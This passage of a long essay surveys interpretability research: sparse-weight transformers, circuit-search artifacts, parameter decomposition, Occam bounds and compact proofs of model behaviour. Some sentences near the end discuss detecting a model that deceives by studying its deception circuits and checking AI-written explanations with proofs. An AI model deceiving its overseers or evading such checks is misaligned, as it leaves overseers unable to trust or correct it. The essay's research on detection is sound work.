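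This was a single layer of a tiny model, but compression clearly made the network harder to understand. The original layer was readable because it had room to keep concepts separate, and a smaller layer could do nearly the same job only by combining them.

### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" between the two at every layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

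Part of the training used hybrid runs. One model, dense or sparse, processed a text up to some layer, a bridge translated its activations, and the other model ran the remaining layers. Training pushed the final predictions of these hybrids towards those of the dense model.

The researchers could then make a change they understood in the sparse model and use the bridge to translate it into the dense one. In a text with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse channel that records the kind of mark so that it indicated a single one. Translating this change made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that helps the model predict whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's prediction moved in the right direction, but less steeply.

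These preliminary results come from two tasks and four-layer models. They show that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes it by the same steps. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusals, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does.

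### Circuits that the network may not use

Researchers find a circuit by training a mask that selects which parts of the network to keep. This training can create abilities as well as reveal existing ones. Masks have turned networks with random weights into good image classifiers without changing any weights, so a small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily what the full network uses.

The researcher who replicated the method in February 2026 found several signs of this problem. One test used sentences such as "when Leo smiled," which the model should continue with "he" or "she" to match the name. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this nonsensical task, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The original task took about 10 nodes,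 so the nonsensical one needed only about 20 more.

Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full network. In one circuit, a node was negative on female names, but in the full network it was positive on male names. In another, an attention head that normally attended to the name attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded to names alone.

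The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A model can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work when the two names differ in gender, as they did in all the examples used for the search. The full model was right on 89% of such sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. But many of the circuits used the second rule and were almost always wrong when the genders were the same, so relying on them would have led to false predictions about the model.

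Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the replication as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and performance. The replication's author concluded that the search method is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. The author had also set removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's team froze them at their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but even choosing between "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes.

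A researcher who works on splitting up networks' weights replied to the replication with an explanation. In a large network, one can nearly always find a set of important nodes whose effects happen to cancel, so removing them all together leaves the answer correct. The remedy is to remove the supposedly unneeded nodes in random combinations, or in combinations chosen to do the most damage. Another reply compared the search to looking through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, which doesn't prove that studying real screws is useless. That is a fair defence of studying circuits in general, but researchers still have to show that a particular circuit came from the network and not from the search.

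The bracket circuit passes this test better than most, because Gao and colleagues used it to correctly predict new mistakes in the full network, which would be unlikely if the circuit were an artifact of the search. The full network also did badly without its circuits. But Gao and colleagues accept that the circuits fall short of a stricter standard, under which every node outside the circuit could take any of its normal values without affecting the task.

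### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by studying single weights instead of searching for circuits. They deleted single weights from otherwise complete networks and asked whether a short rule could describe when each weight matters. They used text like the networks' training data rather than a few chosen tasks.

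For each weight, they found the places in the text where deleting it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules, written as short Python functions, for what those places had in common. To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

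If deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, the rule recovers 75% of the damage. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The last condition excluded rules such as "always". For one weight in Gao's model, the rule "the token is `import` or `from`" recovered all of the damage.

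The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on the text used to write it, on new text, and reliably across ten more pieces of new text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao's model) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from the replication) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from the replication) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
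| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same design and training data. Reliable rules were about six times as common in the sparse model as in the other. The absolute pass rates are less certain, because they changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules. The ranking of the four models stayed the same.

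In the sparse models, the weights that mattered most were also the easiest to explain, and about a quarter of those with large effects had reliable rules. The rules were sometimes more detailed than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in Gao's model detects numbers, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that some of its nine input weights specialised in numbers with one, two or three digits.

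Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule. Some may have had explanations that the rules couldn't express, because nearly all the rules looked only at a token and its immediate neighbours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that zero weights need no explanation, so a large majority of all the weights are interpretable. That is true, but it mostly restates how sparse the model is. The rules also describe when a weight matters rather than what it does. Someone with a rule for every weight would have tens of thousands of rules and would still have to work out how the weights combine.

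### Splitting dense weights into parts

Single weights in dense models are rarely interpretable, but combinations of them might be. Parameter decomposition expresses a trained network's weights as a sum of parts, without changing the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions: the parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

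A small example shows how this can help even when no weight is zero. Suppose a layer takes in two numbers, x and y, and outputs 3x + y and x + 3y. All four of its weights are nonzero. But we can split the layer into two parts:

- One part adds 2(x + y) to both outputs.
- The other adds x − y to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

When x and y are equal, the second part does nothing, and when they are opposite, the first does nothing, so in either case a reader needs to understand only half of the layer.

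Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used this approach to split a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Each part responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. When the researchers allowed more parts, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that the method found divisions that exist in the network.

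They also applied the remedy for misleading circuits. If the method labels some parts unnecessary for an input, the model should still work when an adversary removes the most damaging combination of them. Parts that only cancel each other out fail this requirement, because removing just one of them would change the answer.

The adversary makes explanations much longer. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched without an adversary for a small set of parts that could make this prediction, they found six, which gave "her" a probability of 90%. But when an adversary could bring back some of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that allowed for the adversary needed 150 parts, which still gave "her" a probability of 44% when the adversary was present. For a task that involved closing an angle bracket, the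 search found 14 parts without the adversary and 158 with it.

Four of the six parts carry the information that the princess is female to the next word, and the other two detect the verb "lost", after which a pronoun is likely. These parts had some of the strongest effects in the larger set, so the short account describes a real way the model reaches the answer. But it leaves out the parts that stop the model from predicting a different word. A person could remember the short account and use it to predict the word "her", but not to predict what would happen if someone altered the network.

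Even the longer accounts are approximate. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the parts that their method marked as necessary for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had after 12% of its training. Stronger adversaries could still break the decomposition. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the model has only 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

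### Weights that do nothing useful

Many of the connections between units may be accidental, even when the units are readable. Turner and colleagues studied such connections in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model in terms of its input tokens, positions, output tokens and 4,096 features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. Calculating the direct effect of each of these units on the others produced 331 million "virtual weights", over 100 times as many weights as the original model had.

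Some virtual weights are what the researchers call interference. The model represents 4,096 tokens in a channel with only 256 dimensions, so unrelated tokens overlap, and an overlap can look like a meaningful connection. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token. That combination never occurs in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Training never removed it because other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

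The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues instead estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more harm, whatever the number removed.

By the standards of pruning, 85% sparsity for such a small loss is a good result. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times as many as the original model had. Turner and colleagues also estimated that nearly half of all the virtual weights help the model at least slightly, so ranking them better probably wouldn't reduce the number needed by much. They suspect the solution is to find better units, in which most connections really would be unnecessary. For instance, a model might treat words according to their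 language or part of speech, and one connection between two such groups could replace thousands between individual tokens.

Training with sparse weights avoids interference from the start, because most pairs of units have no connection. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by a member of Gao's team, gives this as the method's big advantage, but adds that it comes at "a terrible cost" in training. The alternative is to take an ordinary network and try to separate the useful connections from the accidental ones afterwards. Neither approach has yet produced a complete explanation of even a small language model.

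## Short code, short proofs and short explanations

A short description of a network proves that the network can't do much worse on new data than it did in training, even if nobody can read the description.

### What a short file guarantees

A network that does well on its training examples may have learned something general, or it may have memorised the answers. The Occam bound limits how much of its success could be memorisation. If a network learned from n examples and someone can write it down in L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

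test error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

Test error is the share of wrong answers on new examples of the same kind. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose someone picks a network before seeing any data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. Training picks a network after seeing the data, so the guarantee must cover every network it might have picked. The proof allows each one a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L), which is larger for networks with shorter descriptions. As long as no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most δ.
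3. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

A 400 KB image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs has a description of 3.2 million bits, so the gap between its training and test error is at most √(3.2 × 0.693 / 2.56), or about 0.93. If it got 5% of the training photographs wrong, this bound would guarantee a test error below 98%. That is a very weak guarantee, since guessing at random among the thousand classes gives an error of 99.9%. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require a file smaller than 5 KB.

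Ordinary compression leaves networks far too large for the bound to guarantee anything. At 90% sparsity and 4 bits per weight, a network that started with ten million weights takes up about 8.7 million bits, including the positions of the remaining weights. The bound on its gap would be about 1.5, and no error rate can exceed 1.

Even so, a small file that fits its training data is good evidence of regularity in the data. If the labels in ImageNet were random, each would carry about 10 bits, and memorising them all would take about 1.6 MB. A 400 KB network that gets nearly all the real labels right must therefore be using patterns that many photographs share. Compressibility is thus evidence that a network is simpler than its original size suggests, but it doesn't identify the patterns the network uses.

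Researchers have since found tighter bounds. Wenda Zhou and colleagues proved in 2018 that a compressed classifier would get fewer than 96.5% of new ImageNet photographs wrong, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues lowered this to 93.5% in 2022. In 2024, Lotfi's team obtained informative bounds for a language model with 70 billion weights, partly by counting each token, instead of each document, as an example, which makes n much larger. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues found that the guaranteed gap shrinks as models grow if training data grows in proportion, partly because quantization harms larger models less.

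### Codes that nobody could read

The compression behind these bounds can make a network harder to read. Lotfi and colleagues trained image classifiers along a limited number of randomly chosen directions and stored only how far each network had moved along them. For a network with ten million weights and a thousand directions, the file would hold a thousand numbers. Each number would shift all ten million weights slightly, so nobody could say what any one of them does.

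They also got a better bound for CIFAR-10 by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The guaranteed maximum error fell from 58% to 35% because the file had to record only the changes to that network. But the file is useless without the original network, so explaining the result would mean explaining both that network and the changes.

An even shorter description exists for someone who has the training data. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Together with the photographs and the random seed, those lines determine every weight in principle. This description can't be used in the Occam bound, because the code for a network mustn't depend on the examples it learned from. It is still an excellent description by the ordinary standards of data compression, but it explains almost nothing about how the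 trained network recognises a dog.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The Occam bound is the same for two networks with equally long descriptions and equal training errors, however differently they work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a measure that depends on the mechanism. They turn an explanation of a network into a proof of a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the method can grade explanations from any source.

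Gross and colleagues tried this on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no layers of neurons. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and they were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The networks use a simple method in which the attention head pays more attention to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 3, 50, 20, 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 47. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, so the explanation also suggests looking for mistakes in sequences made up entirely of such numbers, which are only about one in 7,000.

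The crudest proof uses none of this and consists of running the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Running it on half of them would guarantee an accuracy of about half. Understanding the network is useful if it gives a better guarantee than running it on sequences does for the same amount of work.

| Proof | Understanding it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
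| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The right answer comes from attending to one number, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | Larger numbers also get more attention, whatever the last number is | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is named for the number of cases it checks, which grows with the cube of the number of possible input numbers. It relies on attention producing a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 63 and the last is 40. If the network is right when the remaining places contain only 10s, 63s or both, and also when they contain only 25s, 63s or both, then it is right when they contain a mixture of 10s, 25s and 63s. So the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The researchers estimate that the brute-force method could check about four of the 16.8 million sequences with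 the same amount of work.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more understanding of the network. They measured understanding by counting the free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation. That count fell from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the best proof shorter than that. Proofs also gave better guarantees when the explanation was more faithful to the network. Some proofs assumed that attention depends only on the size of a number, and proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks in which this was closer to true.

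This is some of the clearest evidence linking a kind of shortness to understanding. But short proofs and short explanations, though related, can exist without each other. A person can't read a proof with two million operations. They follow the general argument that the calculation gives a valid guarantee, and a computer does the calculation. By contrast, the explanation that the network attends to the largest number and copies it fits in one sentence and predicts nearly every answer.

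### Small errors that a proof can't ignore

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees largely because they must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd. Another part subtracts 4 when it is even and adds 6 when it is odd. Together they always add 1. A proof that bounds each part separately must allow for a total of −9, with −5 from the first and −4 from the second, although this combination never occurs.

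In the trained networks, the positions of the numbers slightly affect attention. Gross and colleagues set that effect to zero, and average accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. That could reasonably satisfy an experimenter, but a proof also has to show that many such small effects don't add up to a wrong answer. For the same networks, replacing a careful limit on one set of these effects with a cruder one lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63% to about 0.0003%.

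The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the same work, gives an example that involves multiplying several matrices. The true value of the error measure was about 1.8, but a method that avoided the multiplication could guarantee only that it was below about 97.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, some networks will have a short explanation that is true and useful but no short proof that it is accurate. The lack of a short proof would then be weak evidence against a short explanation. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that further training might reduce the noise, and that sampling might replace strict proof for the parts without structure.

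Nobody knows how well the approach would work on a realistic network. The test networks had no layers of neurons, and Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps, such as those in neurons, seem to be the hardest parts to compress. The researchers also gained no major new insight into the networks from the proofs, because they had already worked out the mechanism by other means.

### The record of a network at work

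Gross also made a claim that bears directly on pruning and quantization. He told Filan that the thing to shorten is the record of every calculation the network does on all its data, not the list of its weights. The record is vastly longer than the list. A language model with a billion weights does roughly two billion operations per token, so running it on 20 billion tokens takes about 40 billion billion operations.

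Compression does little to shorten this record. Deleting half the weights removes at most half the operations, and quantization doesn't change the number of operations. By contrast, the cubic proof in the four-number example needed about four million times fewer operations than brute force, because one argument covered many inputs at once.

A network's file can even get larger while the record of each run gets shorter. Gross's example is a network with many more units, trained so that few are active on any input. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that wider sparse networks were easier to read, and it helps explain why file size is such a poor guide to readability.

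Lee Sharkey had made a similar argument in April 2024 while discussing his research plan, *Sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda*. His answers to readers are collected in *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*. Another researcher, Erik Jenner, objected that sparse autoencoders don't obviously give shorter descriptions, since they add features and lose accuracy. If some loss of accuracy is acceptable, Jenner wrote, one could get a shorter description by training a smaller model. Sharkey answered that the smaller model would have to do much the same work on the same data with fewer units, so a description of that work would be about as long as before.

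Jenner also pointed out that a description can be too sparse. With enough features, each input could have its own, and the description would be useless even though only one feature was ever active at a time. Sharkey replied that such a description would also grow in proportion to the dataset, whereas a good one would reuse the same parts for new combinations of inputs. That is a reasonable answer, but Jenner still wanted to know what counts as a part, when a part is active and how to measure the total length. In a comment that appears in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, Gross suggested treating a formal proof as the explanation and measuring its length. That settles how to count, but the two-million-step proof shows that the count doesn't measure what a person can keep in mind.

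### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known example of a trained network with a short explanation comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. Their network is a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 80 is 150, so the answer is 37. The network learned from about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

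It solves the problem by turning numbers into angles, much as a clock does with hours. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. It represents each input, a and b, by the sine and cosine of its angle, wa or wb.
2. It combines them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
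3. It gives each possible answer c a score of

   cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. This also works for sums above 113, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of full circles, so 150 and 37 get the same score.

The network uses about five values of k at once. One isn't enough because with k = 1 the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.9985, so a slight error could make a wrong answer score highest. If the network adds the scores for k = 1 and k = 15, the right answer scores 2 and its strongest rival about 1.83. This increases the margin more than a hundredfold, from 0.0015 to 0.17, because an answer that comes close on one circle is usually further away on the other.

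Nanda and colleagues found this by analysing the full network rather than shrinking it. They noticed regular waves in its weights and activations, and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, to identify the frequencies that mattered. They then checked that removing those frequencies made the network fail, while removing the others did not. Training did include a penalty on large weights, which helped the network discard answers it had memorised, so pressure towards simplicity played a part. But the finished network still had all its weights. Quantizing them to 4 bits would have produced a file of about 100 KB that contained no explicit sines or cosines.

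No one could have found the explanation by looking only at the network's answers. Other researchers later found that some networks add by averaging the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles, so a person who understands only the task wouldn't know which method a given network uses. Gross considers that later work comparably rigorous, and says Nanda and colleagues' results drew him into interpretability.

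The example shows that a network with hundreds of thousands of weights can have an explanation that fits on a page. But modular addition is about as favourable as a task can be, because it has one rule and no exceptions, and mathematicians knew the identities long before anyone trained the network.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that most useful networks do not have short explanations. They compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. People have written many books of advice on Go, but none comes close to capturing strong play. Any small set of rules for Go leaves out others that still matter a good deal.

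Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world, because so many facts about that world follow no underlying rule. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that one in a famous song is red. Nobody could deduce these facts from one another. To match a person's knowledge of thousands of kinds of objects, a network has to store a great many such details, and they think that communicating a working model of such a network is presumably hopeless.

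Some people hope for a higher-level description, like the one physicists use to predict a gas's behaviour from its temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works because the molecules are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting their behaviour. The cells of a brain may each be different and shaped by a lifetime of experience, and the same could be said of a trained network's weights.

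Their evidence from compression was that researchers couldn't readily reduce ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 weights, and that the reduced networks were still unreadable. Even networks for handwritten digits were hard to put in a readable form. Researchers have since explained some small networks and circuits, so the claim was too pessimistic about narrow tasks. It has held up well for broad knowledge. Models trained on invented biographies need about as many bits as the biographies contain, and small language models have improved much faster at reasoning than at recalling facts.

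The argument is weaker as a claim about mechanisms, since a network that stores a million unrelated facts may look them all up in the same simple way. Lillicrap and Kording allow for something similar when they divide systems into compact principles and incompressible data, such as the photographs a network learns from. But they look for the principles in how a network learns: its design, the loss that training lowers and the rule that updates its weights. People understand these principles and can use them to build better networks, but not to predict how a particular network will classify a particular photograph. By that standard, these principles explain where the network came from but not how it works.

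### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar case against detailed explanations of large models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The most advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph, less than a kilobyte, in mind. They doubt that anyone could reduce such a model to an explanation that short. If someone did, they argue, it might mean that the model had never needed to be so large and that engineers could make it far more efficient.

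They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. They also warn that a summary would leave out the unusual cases where simple rules fail, which are often the ones that matter most for safety.

The warning about unusual cases is well supported, since compressed networks often lose rare abilities while their average scores hardly change. The comparison of sizes is less convincing, because it compares a whole model with a single paragraph. Few people want one paragraph that explains everything a model does. A paragraph may be enough to explain a specific behavior, such as how the model closes quotation marks or how it refuses dangerous requests.

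A model with a short explanation also can't necessarily be made much smaller. Anyone who knows the rule for modular addition can replace the whole network with a line of code. But if a model looks up facts by a simple method, its replacement would still need the facts.

Hinton's remark excludes only rules simple enough for people to have thought of. A network might still use rules that nobody had thought of but that people could follow once they saw them. For example, few people would have guessed that a network would add by rotating around five circles. A pedestrian detector might also use such rules, though it deals with far more variety than an adding network.

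Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study broad patterns of activity than individual neurons and circuits, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. Lillicrap and Kording's point about gases applies here too. Broad patterns may be enough to detect or alter a tendency such as dishonesty, but an account that ignores the details can't be expected to predict behaviour that depends on them.

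### The engine and the blueprint

Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on splitting networks' weights into simpler parts, thinks arguments about length miss what is most puzzling. His comments in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* were a response to researchers who hope to make models safe by describing every part of them, but they also apply to the argument about terabytes. He compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar would need to learn the principle of the combustion engine, and wouldn't want a drawing of every plate and cable, however detailed. Bushnaq similarly wanted to know how anything like GPT-4 could talk at all. He would be satisfied if he could sketch a program that talked and write it himself, without training.

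Lillicrap and Kording propose nearly the same test. They say that anyone with a good language for describing trained networks could use it to write powerful networks directly. Bushnaq's program would only have to speak, while theirs would have to recognise objects or play Go as well as the trained networks do. So Bushnaq could be right that language models have a few principles people could learn, even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that no readable program would match a model's full performance.

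But language models may not have an engine in this sense. One person replied to Bushnaq that the closest thing to his sketch might be disappointing, while the account that really explained the model might be tremendously complex. Another suspected that models are mostly vast collections of rules of thumb, with an elegant method only where the task has one, and guessed that even a tiny model trained on children's stories would turn into tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code.

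A member of the compact-proofs team disagreed, arguing that the scholar, given enough basic physics, could follow a complete frame-by-frame account of the car and would eventually accept that it moves. He would then only have to fit the account into his head at once. For neural networks, people already understand the basic steps, multiplication and addition. This is a fair description of the problem, but fitting the account into one's head is the hard part, and an explanation is short only if it fits. The principle of the engine helps because a few ideas, such as burning fuel to push a piston, replace millions of frames.

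The car comparison can't settle whether such ideas exist for language models, because engineers designed the engine around a principle they understood, but nobody designed a language model's circuits. Modular addition shows that training can produce a principle without a designer, and the quotation-mark circuit shows that this can happen in a model of code. Neither example comes close to explaining how a model holds a conversation.

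### A manual of ten million books

In the discussion of Sharkey's plan, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that a complete explanation of a network's behaviour probably couldn't be much shorter than the network. For a 10-terabyte model, this would mean a manual as long as ten million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using concepts that people already have might shorten it a hundredfold, to 100,000 copies, which would still take about 270 years to read at one a day.

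Sharkey agreed that the estimate seemed reasonable. Storage experiments suggest that it could be somewhat too high, even before taking human concepts into account. If the weights take 16 bits each, the model has five trillion of them. At about 3.6 bits of capacity per weight, they could store at most about 2.3 terabytes of information, which is still more than two million books.

A manual might also be very long and still be inaccurate. Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a layer's activations with its reconstruction of them and measuring how well the model then predicts text. Bushnaq found that the best published result at the time came from an autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features. With a single layer reconstructed this way, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the 16 million features left out much of what the later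 training had added.

One of Sharkey's two answers to Greenblatt was that AI systems could do most of the reading. Greenblatt thought this plausible and probably necessary, and had himself suggested that the manual might exist only implicitly, with pages written when someone asked a question. This would make a long explanation usable, but not short. The person asking would also have to trust the system that answered or have some way to check it. Gross offers compact proofs as one way to check, since a system can't fake a proof, and people can grade its explanation by the proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. So far this works only for very small networks.

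Sharkey also answered that people may not need the whole manual. Checking a model for deception, he suggested, might require explaining only 0.0001% of it, the circuits that are active when it deceives. For a 10-terabyte model, that is 10 megabytes, or about ten books, which one person could read in a few weeks. Other uses of the manual, such as developing methods that keep working when a model is trained against them, might require nearly all of it.

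This is the most promising reply because it requires a short explanation only of something in particular, not of the whole model. The difficulty is knowing which small part of the model to study. Someone who finds a circuit for deception can study it without understanding the rest of the model, but a short explanation of that circuit can't by itself show that the model has no other way to deceive. Showing that requires a claim about the whole model.
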